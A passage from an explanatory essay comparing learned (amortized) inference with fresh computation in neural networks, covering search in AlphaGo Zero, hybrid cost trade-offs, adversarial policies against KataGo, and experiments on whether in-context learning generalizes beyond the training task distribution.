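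This is good evidence that amortization can distort the updating rule itself. But a network with a single hidden unit is severely limited, and a larger one might learn to combine base rates and evidence properly over a much wider range of questions.

### A search inside the network

The learned function, which Millidge contrasts with search, could itself contain a search. For some problems, the best way to produce the right output may be to solve the problem directly, so training might build a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge raises this possibility in a postscript but thinks current architectures make it difficult, because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of steps and cannot easily explore a tree of options.

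Several readers thought this too pessimistic. One replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that networks of this kind can compute a very wide range of functions. Another imagined a learner that tries a standard search algorithm and random behaviour, and keeps whichever does better on the training data. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that training can select a direct optimizer. Others pointed out that a language model's output becomes part of its next input, so it can carry out a long calculation in writing even though each pass is short. A more sceptical reader answered that behaviour that looks like search could come from a large collection of learned heuristics, which might fail in new conditions.

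If a network does contain a search, its behaviour still depends on how it generalizes. But it only has to represent the new problem and the goal well enough for the search to find the answer, which may be much easier than generalizing directly to the right answer.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that fixed weights impose a deeper limit. The example is a network trained to imitate a second system as that system learns an Atari game from scratch over a million weight updates. The network's own weights are then frozen, so it has to reproduce all of that learning in the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a small amount of learning this way, but argues that it can't imitate a long process in which each new concept builds on earlier ones. Byrnes also argues that writing notes doesn't help,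 because the network reads them with the same weights it had at the start.

A commenter responded that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly, so each later pass would start with a better grasp of the new concepts. Byrnes's point about weights is serious, but the disagreement is about how much a model can learn from a long text in practice, which thought experiments can't settle.

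### Fewer rules than situations

The best reply to the sceptics is that situations vary far more than the rules needed to handle them. Dasgupta gives the example of addition, where someone who knows the rules can add two numbers they have never seen. There are 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, but the method taught in schools requires only 200 cases, the sums of two single digits with or without a carry. A training set could easily include all 200 cases, but only a tiny fraction of the pairs. Novelty may return as a problem at the level of procedures, but it could be far smaller there.

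*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) is a practical example. Psychologists often model a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, and they try many versions of such models. Usually, they need to train a separate network to estimate each version's parameters from data. Huang and colleagues instead trained one network, CogFormerV2, to cover 14.6 billion versions from three model families. The versions differed in which parameters the network had to estimate and which experimental conditions affected them.

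Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated datasets, so it could have covered at most about 1.3% of the versions. The network still gave accurate estimates, with well-calibrated uncertainty, on 1,000 randomly chosen versions. Training one network for billions of versions reduced accuracy only slightly. On benchmark versions from the three families, its normalized errors were 0.054, 0.082 and 0.049, compared with 0.046, 0.075 and 0.043 for networks trained on a single version each.

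The network did less well on a fourth family, in which evidence accumulates in a different way. It recovered some of the parameters, but its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. Further training on 12.8 million simulations from the new family reduced its median error on one benchmark from 0.228 to 0.171 and improved its calibration. Its median error across the benchmarks for that family was still 0.134, compared with 0.076 for the specialized networks. The network handled new combinations of familiar parts easily, but its weights had to change for it to handle a new kind of model. This fits the sceptics' argument, although three families are very few to generalize from.

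The divide was starker in Howell (2026), *Model of Models*, where a network read three worked examples of a grid puzzle and generated the weights of a second network to solve it. The system solved 11.5% of new computer-generated puzzles that followed rules from its training, and none of the benchmark puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Because it solved so few puzzles even when the rules were familiar, its failure on unfamiliar ones is weak evidence about what a better system could do.

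### Withholding rules from training

Both sides can accept that networks handle new instances of familiar rules, but they disagree about how well networks handle unfamiliar rules as training covers more rules. An experimenter could withhold some families of rules, train networks on increasing numbers of the others, and test each network on the withheld families with its weights frozen. If the error on withheld rules fell towards the error on familiar ones, the reply that training can feasibly cover enough rules would be right. If the gap remained even as performance on familiar rules kept improving, that would support the sceptics. The withheld rules would have to require behaviour that no mixture of the training rules provides, and the experimenter would have to score coherence and accuracy separately.

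Byrnes proposes a version of this test for language models. Researchers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, but says nobody has run the experiment.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe something close to it in *Introducing talkie*. They trained language models on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and tested them on Python programming. Each prompt included some example programs, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than otherwise identical models trained on the modern web, but performance improved slowly and steadily with model size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small modifications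 of the examples. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

The result is a modest success on a kind of task that did not exist when the training text was written. Later text that leaked into the training data may have helped, since the researchers found that their largest model had learned some details of the Second World War and its aftermath. It would be strong evidence for the reply if larger models trained on cleaner data went on to write programs quite unlike those in the prompt, but the sceptics' case would be much stronger if those models still made only small modifications.

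## The view that fresh computation must do the work on novel cases

A model that can only make small changes to example programs might still solve an unfamiliar problem if it tried enough changes and had a way to tell which ones helped. This suggests a hybrid system in which training supplies good first guesses and the habit of refining them, and direct computation corrects the guesses that are wrong for the case at hand. Millidge expects many capable systems to work this way. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), a paper on planning algorithms, explains why the two go well together. A search can find a strong action in one situation but learns nothing that carries over to others, while a neural network can generalize across situations. The paper describes a cycle in which each improves the other.

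### Guessing and searching in Go

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Given a board position, its network produces a probability for each possible move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program could simply play the most probable move. Instead, it runs a search that records three numbers for each move: the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and Q, the average value of the positions reached through that move. The search repeats three steps:

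1. From the current position, follow the moves with the highest Q + U until reaching a position not yet examined. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), so it favours moves that the network recommends and the search has seldom tried.
2. Have the network evaluate the new position once.
3. Update Q and N for every move along the path.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.2, and the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N). The search tries A first. If the resulting position has a value of −0.2, A's score falls to −0.2 + 0.7/2 = 0.15, which is below B's 0.2, so the search tries B next. If that position has a value of 0.3, B's score rises to 0.3 + 0.2/2 = 0.4, and the search keeps returning to B as long as the positions beyond it look good. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and favoured the moves with the most visits.

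In a tournament with five seconds per move, the full program achieved an Elo rating of 5,185, and the raw network without search achieved 3,055. This gap is enormous, since a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. But training had clearly stored a great deal of skill in the raw network, which was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. That version used search and was rated 3,144.

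The search improves on the network even though it relies on the network's evaluations. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) suggest that this is partly because errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. Their program, AlphaZero, also had the exact rules of each game, so it could simulate unfamiliar positions correctly and score any finished game without the network. The network's good first guesses about which moves were promising made the search very selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while the conventional engine Stockfish examined 70 million, and AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

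Both programs also trained their networks on the results of search. Each network learned to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win, so its initial guesses in later searches already reflected some of that computation.

A network without search seems to lose more strength than programs that search when the game changes. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to imitate Stockfish's moves in about 525 million positions. They then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, all of which search. It came third of the six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Its moves were still legal 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96% in Horde, so its knowledge of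 how the pieces move transferred much better than its strategy.

The Chess960 result is more informative than the Horde result because the object of the game stays the same as in standard chess. In Horde, Black wins by capturing every pawn, and the rival engine had that rule built in while the network did not. The network's rating on the website Lichess was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings.

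### Refining an estimate in steps

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, apply repeated refinement to learning itself. They start with a formula that covers many kinds of learner:

prediction = f(x, g(D)).

Here D is a set of examples from a new task and x is the query. The function g turns the examples into a summary, θ, and f uses θ to answer the query. A learned optimizer is a trained rule for updating a neural network's weights. In that case g is learned, θ is the set of weights, and f is a fixed architecture. With in-context learning, g passes on the examples unchanged and f is learned. A designer can also train both. For example, to predict how objects move on different planets, f could learn the laws of motion that all planets share, and g could learn to estimate the local strength of gravity.

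Most such systems process the examples in one pass, which limits how many they can use. Mittal and colleagues instead apply one trained network, h, repeatedly:

θᵢ₊₁ = h(θᵢ, Bᵢ),

where Bᵢ is a new batch of up to 100 examples. They train h to make the best immediate improvement at each step, without considering later steps. The network can receive the examples, the gradient, or both. The gradient measures how the error on the batch would change with a small change to each part of θ. It points towards a better θ, but it discards information, since different batches can have the same gradient. The in-context version has no θ. It refines its prediction for the query directly and uses only the examples.

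One test was linear regression with 100 unknown coefficients. Always predicting zero would give a squared error of about 100, and noise in the data accounts for about 0.06. When the network received only gradients, its error was 51.3 after one step, 4.1 after five and 0.5 after ten. After the same numbers of steps, its error was 16.3, 0.5 and 0.3 with only examples, and 25.1, 0.6 and 0.4 with both.

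The researchers also used image classification tasks with randomly reassigned labels, so the network had to learn the labels from the examples. The in-context version had these error rates:

| Training images | Test images | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Digits | 24.9% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 31.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Same collection | 43.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
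| Photographs (ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 59.4% | 54.2% |

Refinement helped less on unfamiliar kinds of image than on familiar ones. Ten steps removed 61% of the one-step error on digits, which were familiar, but only 24% on clothing, which was not. More steps sometimes increased the error. In a task of putting variables in causal order, the error on one set of shifted data fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five steps but rose to 0.61 after ten.

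The results are mixed on whether gradients, which the system computes afresh from the new data, are especially useful on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained the learned-optimizer version on ImageNet and tested it on CIFAR-10, ten steps gave an error of 14.7% with gradients alone and 28.8% with examples alone. When they trained it on digits and tested it on clothing, examples alone gave a lower error than gradients alone (35.3% against 43.5%), and combining the two gave the lowest error, 32.0%.

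These gains come partly from extra evidence. Each step brings a new batch, so a ten-step run sees up to ten times as much evidence as a one-step run. Splitting the evidence into batches also saves computation. The computation in a pass grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten passes over 100 examples take 10 × 100² = 100,000 units, while one pass over all 1,000 would take 1,000,000. Testing whether further computation helps when the evidence stays the same would require giving the network the same batch at every step.

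### What the extra computation costs

A single pass through a network uses the same amount of computation no matter how hard the case is. A procedure of variable length can run longer on a difficult case, but the extra computation offsets some of what amortization saves.

Suppose a system always produces a trained answer, at cost a, and falls back on direct computation, at cost d, in a fraction f of cases. If checking which cases need it costs almost nothing, the average cost per case is

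C = a + f × d.

With the earlier figures of 1 unit for a trained answer and 100 for direct computation, f = 1% gives C = 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2, and f = 20% gives C = 1 + 0.20 × 100 = 21. Direct computation therefore takes 100 times as many units per case as the trained system alone, 50 times as many as the hybrid at f = 1%, and less than 5 times as many as the hybrid at f = 20%. Including the 1,000,000 units used for training, a million cases would take the hybrid 3 million units at f = 1% and 22 million at f = 20%, compared with 100 million for computing every case directly.

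If a fraction f of cases need direct computation, the hybrid can reduce total computation by at most a factor of 1/f, so making the network faster cannot solve this problem. When f is one fifth, the reduction is at most fivefold, even if the trained answers require no computation.

*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) measured these fractions in a system that estimates the parameters of statistical models. A trained network first proposes estimates, and the system accepts them if the dataset resembles the training data. Otherwise it tries to correct them by giving more weight to the proposals that fit the model better. If that fails, it runs Markov chain Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method.

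On four problems, the fraction f of datasets that needed the slow method was about 0.6%, 1.1%, 4.5% and 12%. The whole system, including training, was roughly 120, 60, 15 and 5 times faster than using the slow method for everything. All four speedups are below the limit of 1/f, which is about 179, 87, 22 and 8. For the problem with the highest f, the researchers deliberately drew the test cases from a range twice as wide as in training. The problems differ in other ways, but this fits the expectation that novelty raises f, so that a hybrid needs the most computation where it is most needed.

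### Knowing when to compute

The formula assumes that the system can identify which cases need more computation. The main objection to the hybrid view is that this ability is itself learned, so it may fail on unfamiliar cases. A system that makes a bad first guess and does not flag it for checking will do no better than a purely amortized one. Li and colleagues found that their first check, which measures how far a dataset lies from the training data, sometimes accepted poor estimates for datasets that looked ordinary.

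Language models that reason step by step face this choice with every question. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found that an AI agent sometimes reasoned at length for no benefit and sometimes stopped too soon and got the answer wrong. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe or intend, longer deliberation was associated with failure and limiting deliberation could help.

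Training can improve these decisions. *When2Think* (2026) presents a method that generated 28% less text on a set of competition mathematics problems and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%. Two earlier methods for shortening a model's reasoning lowered accuracy on the same problems by 10.0 and 1.3 points. The skill can also carry over to new material. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) tested a similar method on graduate-level science questions that differed from its training data in format and content. Its responses were 51% shorter, and its accuracy was the highest of the methods compared. This is evidence against the objection, though multiple-choice science questions are a fairly mild kind of novelty.

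A system can also decide to compute further and do it badly. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that tree search improves play only if the network's values are accurate enough. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent to exploit this weakness in KataGo, a superhuman program that combines a network with search. The opponent steered games towards ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. The opponent could still win when KataGo's search made 10 million visits per move, and one of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer.

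KataGo's developer later added positions of this kind to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newly trained opponent still won 56% of games against the updated program at 65,536 visits per move. More search lowered such opponents' win rates but didn't remove the weakness. These opponents were trained to find the positions KataGo plays worst, so the results don't measure how often it would fail in the same way on ordinary novel positions. But they show that a blind spot from training can persist even when a program does a large amount of fresh computation.

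### Checks that do not depend on training

KataGo's search usually has to stop long before the end of the game and rely on the network's evaluation. A system that can test a finished answer has a more reliable check. If a program gives the wrong output when it runs, the failure is visible whether or not the problem resembles anything in training. A proof checker tests each step against fixed rules, so mathematicians can accept AI proofs of open problems without trusting the system's judgement. Such tests are the best reply to the objection, because a learned sense of when to stop matters less if the system can continue until an answer passes.

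An external check can make an unreliable model reliable, provided that some of the model's guesses are right. If 2% of its attempts at a problem are correct and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If only one attempt in 100,000 is correct, the chance is 0.1%. The check works equally well in both cases, but training determines how often the model produces a correct answer. Checks can also miss errors, since a program may pass every available test and still be wrong.

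Many decisions have no external check when they are made, but computation can still make the beliefs behind them coherent. The agent that priced rain at 0.60 and no rain at 0.50 could divide both prices by their total, giving about 0.545 and 0.455. This removes the Dutch book without any new information about the weather, but the agent would need weather records to make sure its prices were also accurate.

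## In-context learning on tasks outside the training range

If training on a wide enough range of tasks gives a network a general updating procedure, the network should keep learning from its input on tasks outside that range. Sceptics expect it to do well inside the range and badly outside it. Those who would leave novel cases to direct computation expect the same of any network that answers in a single pass.

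Most experiments on this question use linear functions. The experimenter chooses a hidden list of D coefficients, w. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of D random numbers and y = w·x + noise. Multiplying each number in x by its coefficient and adding the results gives w·x. A transformer reads the pairs in order and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Each w is a separate task, so the transformer has to estimate w from the examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed.

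Statisticians know the best answers to this problem, which makes it easy to judge a network. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the examples, and without noise it recovers w exactly from D examples. If there is noise, and the coefficients come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best method is ridge regression, which shrinks the estimate towards zero:

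ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X contains the inputs seen so far, y the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

An early version of the test, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), used 20 coefficients and no noise. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. But training drew new coefficients from the whole bell curve every time, so no test task lay outside the training range.

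### From memorizing to learning

Later experimenters limited the training tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built the tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they applied the same random linear transformation to every image and shuffled the labels. A transformer could handle such a task either by memorizing it during training or by learning it from the labelled examples in its input.

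With few training tasks, the network memorized them all and the examples did not help it. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from, so the examples helped only on tasks it had been trained on. Once there were at least 8,192 (2¹³) training tasks, it could also learn new ones. Trained only on digits, it reached 62% accuracy on pictures of clothing after 99 labelled examples, where guessing would give 10%. It did as well as a network trained on clothing from the start. Ordinary gradient descent reached 51% with the same number of examples.

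The network scored 19% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 15% on photographs of house numbers. These low scores may be due more to the difficulty of learning to classify photographs from 99 examples than to novelty, since gradient descent scored even lower, at 15% and 10%.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, returned to linear functions, where they could compare a network with two ideal predictors. They trained a transformer only on a fixed list of tasks drawn from the bell curve, then tested it on new tasks from the same curve. Each task had eight coefficients and up to 16 examples. The ideal predictors are the Bayesian mixture predictor for the listed tasks, which has the lowest possible average error in training, and ridge regression, which is best for the whole bell curve.

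The two predictors can give very different answers. Suppose each task has one coefficient, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training list contains just two tasks, with coefficients of 0.5 and −1. A new task has a coefficient of 2, so the correct answer for x = 3 is 6. Its first two examples are noise-free, with y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 4 at x = 2. The mixture predictor puts nearly all its weight on 0.5, the closer of the two training coefficients, and predicts 1.5 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/(1² + 2² + 0.25) = 1.90 and predicts 5.7.

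With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the mixture predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer moved towards ridge regression much faster than the mixture predictor did. Training longer on the same tasks made the transformer less like ridge regression below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and more like it above. By that threshold, the transformer solved new tasks about as well as possible.

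This is surprising because training rewarded the network for matching the mixture predictor, yet it succeeded on new tasks by falling short of the best possible score on old ones. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had simply learned a blurred version of the listed tasks. They compared it with a mixture predictor blurred by the optimal amount, and the network still did better.

The threshold also grew slowly with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for eight to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number, so a network that needed examples from every region of the space would have needed many more tasks. This supports the argument, made in reply to the sceptics, that there are far fewer rules to learn than situations to apply them to.

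However, the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the old ones. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) distinguishes new tasks drawn from the training distribution from a change in the distribution. It proves that the error stays limited if the training and test distributions are close, but leaves open what happens when they are far apart.

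### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues left a region of tasks out of training to test whether in-context learning would extend to it. Each task had ten coefficients whose squares added up to 1, so each task was a point on the unit sphere in ten-dimensional space. They chose one point as the pole and trained only on tasks within a certain angle of it. Those tasks form a cap, like the region around the North Pole on a globe. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

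They trained 12 transformers on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°. They then tested each one on 5°-wide bands of tasks at various distances from the pole, including some almost directly opposite it. Every test gave the network 50 examples.

When the half-angle was below about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere on the sphere, including in the region that training had left out. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135°. Networks with two, three and ten layers all had the same threshold.

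Given only a few examples, networks trained on small caps beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they had learned roughly where the answer would lie. Networks trained on caps above the threshold performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten examples.

Measured by area, the gap in training was smaller than it appears from the angles. In ten dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a 120° cap covers 94% of it and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. A network that reached the threshold had therefore trained on nearly the whole range of tasks, although the farthest test tasks were still almost 60° from the nearest training task. The result with three coefficients is more impressive, because the threshold was still about 120° even though a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere in that case.

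Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. They combined ten such numbers with the 12 caps and trained four networks for each combination, 480 in all. The results fell into three phases:

- When there were too few tasks for the size of the cap, the network fitted its training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With enough tasks from a small cap, it solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside.
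- With many tasks from a large cap, it solved new tasks across the whole sphere.

The training tasks therefore need to be both numerous and varied.

The researchers found similar transitions for other kinds of function. The threshold was about 135° for a classification task. For small non-linear networks, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the parameters.

### Why an exact Bayesian predictor can't leave the cap

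The exact Bayesian predictor for a cap would fail on the tasks these networks solved. It gives every task outside the cap a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Its estimate of w is always a weighted average of tasks inside the cap, just as the learner trained on coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6 could never predict heads with a probability above 0.6.

Every task in a 120° cap has a component of at least cos 120° = −0.5 along the line to the pole, so any average of such tasks does too. The task directly opposite the pole has a component of −1. An estimate that averages tasks in the cap is therefore off by at least 0.5 on that task, and the average squared error of its predictions is at least 0.25, however many examples it is given. In the experiment with 480 networks, Goddard and colleagues set the cut-off for success on the far side of the sphere at 1% of the maximum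 error, equivalent to 0.04.

A trained network can do better than the exact Bayesian predictor outside the cap because it isn't given the prior. Training only adjusts its weights to reduce its error on tasks inside the cap, and many functions have a low error there. One of them is least squares, which ignores the cap and so works equally well on every part of the sphere. Even networks trained on caps of 45°, which cover less than 1% of the sphere, did better on the far side than the exact Bayesian predictor could.

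These results weaken the simplest argument for learned updating, which is that training works because it brings a network close to the Bayesian mixture for its training tasks. A network that matched that mixture would have generalized worse here. But the results support the broader claim that training can produce a procedure that works on tasks beyond those it was learned from.

A network can depart from the mixture and still be coherent. Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer under a prior that covers every possible w, so a network that matches it makes the same predictions as a coherent agent with that broader prior. But these networks output a single number for y rather than probabilities, so the experiments measure accuracy and provide little evidence about coherence.

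### Speed and simplicity

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested whether a network starts to generalize when it runs out of room to memorize. They gave a one-layer transformer a sequence of 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. All the items came from a fixed list, so the network could either memorize the label of every item on the list or learn to find the matching item in the sequence and read off its label.

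The network switched from memorizing to copying when the list reached about 10,000 items, even though the part that memorizes had enough capacity for 50,000. Nguyen and Reddy concluded that the outcome depends on which of two parts of the network learns first, because that part removes most of the error and leaves the other little to learn from. A longer list takes longer to memorize but doesn't make copying any harder to learn.

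They turned this into a numerical prediction. The time to memorize a list of K items grew as K^0.7, and according to their theory, the time to learn copying is proportional to the sequence length. The list length at which the network switches should therefore grow as the sequence length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so doubling the sequence length would multiply the threshold by 2.7. They measured an exponent of 1.41. They also trained about 250 networks near the threshold, which tended either to learn copying early or never to learn it, as one would expect from a race.

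Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the transition by simplicity. They treat a network's behaviour as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, which covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. The weights depend on a trade-off:

log(odds of memorizing) = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β.

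N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term penalizes the memorizing predictor's greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its penalty grows with the number of tasks. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the behaviour of real networks.

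Early in training, N is small and the penalty outweighs the first term, so the network behaves like the simpler, generalizing predictor. The first term grows with further training, and the network may eventually go back to memorizing. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the return to memorizing take four times as long. With only the three fitted constants, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers very closely on three kinds of problem. For linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average.

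The two accounts are compatible, since a simple rule may also be quicker to learn, but they differ on whether generalization lasts. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, it fades only if a penalty keeps shrinking the weights that copy. Wurgaft and colleagues expect it to fade whenever memorizing gives a lower loss, although with enough tasks this could take longer than anyone would train. They found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, which contradicts Raventós and colleagues' finding that more training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has wider support, with tests on three kinds of problem, while Nguyen and Reddy's race has been demonstrated most directly in a very small network.

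If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, a network may learn a general procedure only temporarily during training. Making the network bigger wouldn't help by itself, because they found that wider networks memorized more. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their smallest networks raised the number of training tasks needed to learn a general procedure.

Simplicity also helps to explain why training on large caps produces general solutions. By specializing to a 15° cap, a network can cut its average squared error before the first example from 1 to about 0.05. Specializing to a 120° cap in ten dimensions cuts the error only to 0.999, which is almost no gain. But in three dimensions it would cut the error to 0.94, a much larger gain, and the threshold was no higher. The trade-off between loss and complexity therefore doesn't seem to explain why the threshold is at 120°.

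### Matching the training to the test

The angle of a cap is a crude measure of how well training prepares a network for a test. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived a more general measure in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They studied tasks whose coefficients vary more in some directions than in others. They found an exact formula for a simplified transformer's error when the test tasks vary in different directions from the training tasks.

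A simple measure related to theirs divides the variance of the test tasks in each direction by the variance of the training tasks in that direction, then averages the results. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If the test tasks vary in the same way, the score is 1. If they have the same total variance but all of it is in the first direction, the score is (2/1.8 + 0)/2 = 0.56, and the test should be easier. If all of it is in the second direction, the score is (0 + 2/0.2)/2 = 5, and the test should be much harder.

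Letey and colleagues' full measure also accounts for noise and for limited numbers of tasks and examples. In a standard two-layer transformer, which the theory doesn't strictly cover, it ranked test distributions by difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple version. Their theory also shows that adding more training tasks from the same distribution can increase the error when the test tasks are poorly aligned with it. Broad training therefore helps only if it covers the directions that matter for the test tasks.

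*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a firmer limit on which new tasks a transformer can learn in context. Suppose that some training tasks use only the first coefficient and the rest use only the second. A test task that uses both differs from every training task but is a combination of them. Kwon and colleagues proved that, given long enough prompts, a simplified transformer solves such combinations as well as the noise allows. It fails on tasks that need a third coefficient, and its error grows with the task's distance from any combination of the training tasks. In experiments, a small GPT-2-style transformer also succeeded on the combinations.

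On this account, much apparent success outside the training range is recombination. Even a 15° cap contains tasks that can be combined to make any task on the sphere, but Goddard and colleagues' networks failed to generalize from caps that small. Training on tasks that can be combined to make the new ones therefore seems to be necessary for these networks, but it isn't sufficient.

### Is the network running a known algorithm?

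A network that matches least squares might be carrying out a textbook method, and if so, one could hope for it to work as widely as that method does. The leading candidate is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Starting from coefficients of zero, one step of size η on the examples gives

ŵ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

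This is a sum of the earlier outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. A transformer's attention layers work very similarly, comparing the current input with earlier ones and adding up information from those that match. A simplified attention layer can perform this step exactly, and additional layers can perform further steps.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression for linear models. It also reports that trained networks' predictions closely match those of gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. But several methods can give nearly the same answers on familiar data, so matching predictions on that data are weak evidence of which method a network uses. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares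 Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that findings from simplified networks may not carry over to standard ones, since a network may fail to learn an algorithm that it can represent.

Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on tasks with 20 coefficients, using only inputs from a ten-dimensional half of the space, then tested it on inputs from the other half. Least squares works equally well in both halves, but the transformer's error rose sharply. When they mixed inputs from both halves, its error rose gradually with the share of unfamiliar inputs. They found much the same when they restricted the coefficients instead of the inputs.

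*The Illusion of Replacement*, a 2026 review, treats this result as a counterexample to the idea that success at regression shows a network has learned a generalizable procedure. That seems right, but the result doesn't rule out every version of the gradient-descent interpretation, because a network might run part of an algorithm afresh and store the rest.

*Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (2026) shows how this could happen by writing least squares as a simplified transformer whose fixed weights store the inverse of the training inputs' variance. With one coefficient, least squares divides the average of xy by the average of x². Suppose the average of x² was 1 in training and the network has stored that value. If the average is 4 at test time and the true coefficient is w, the average of xy will be about 4w, and the network will estimate the coefficient as 4w instead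 of w. It would still match least squares on every dataset where the average of x² is 1. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, training gave the network no information about half of the input directions.

Hill and colleagues also found that least squares was orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer on familiar inputs, once there were more examples than coefficients. This is less telling, because least squares is almost perfect on data without noise, and transformers are bad at precise arithmetic. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that a transformer's squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent, and traced part of the problem to difficulty with multiplication.

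Hill and colleagues found that on familiar inputs, the network's internal states varied mainly along the same two directions every time. A test based on this pattern accepted 94% of familiar prompts and only 19% of prompts from the other half of the space. The network itself did not use this pattern, but a designer could add such a test to help a system decide when to compute an answer directly.

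These networks are all small, and the evidence on large language models, whose training tasks nobody can list, is less direct. Kwon and colleagues cite experiments on language data in which in-context learning generally succeeded only on familiar distributions. However, Raventós and colleagues suggest that training on a moderate variety of tasks might be enough for language models to learn quite unfamiliar ones.

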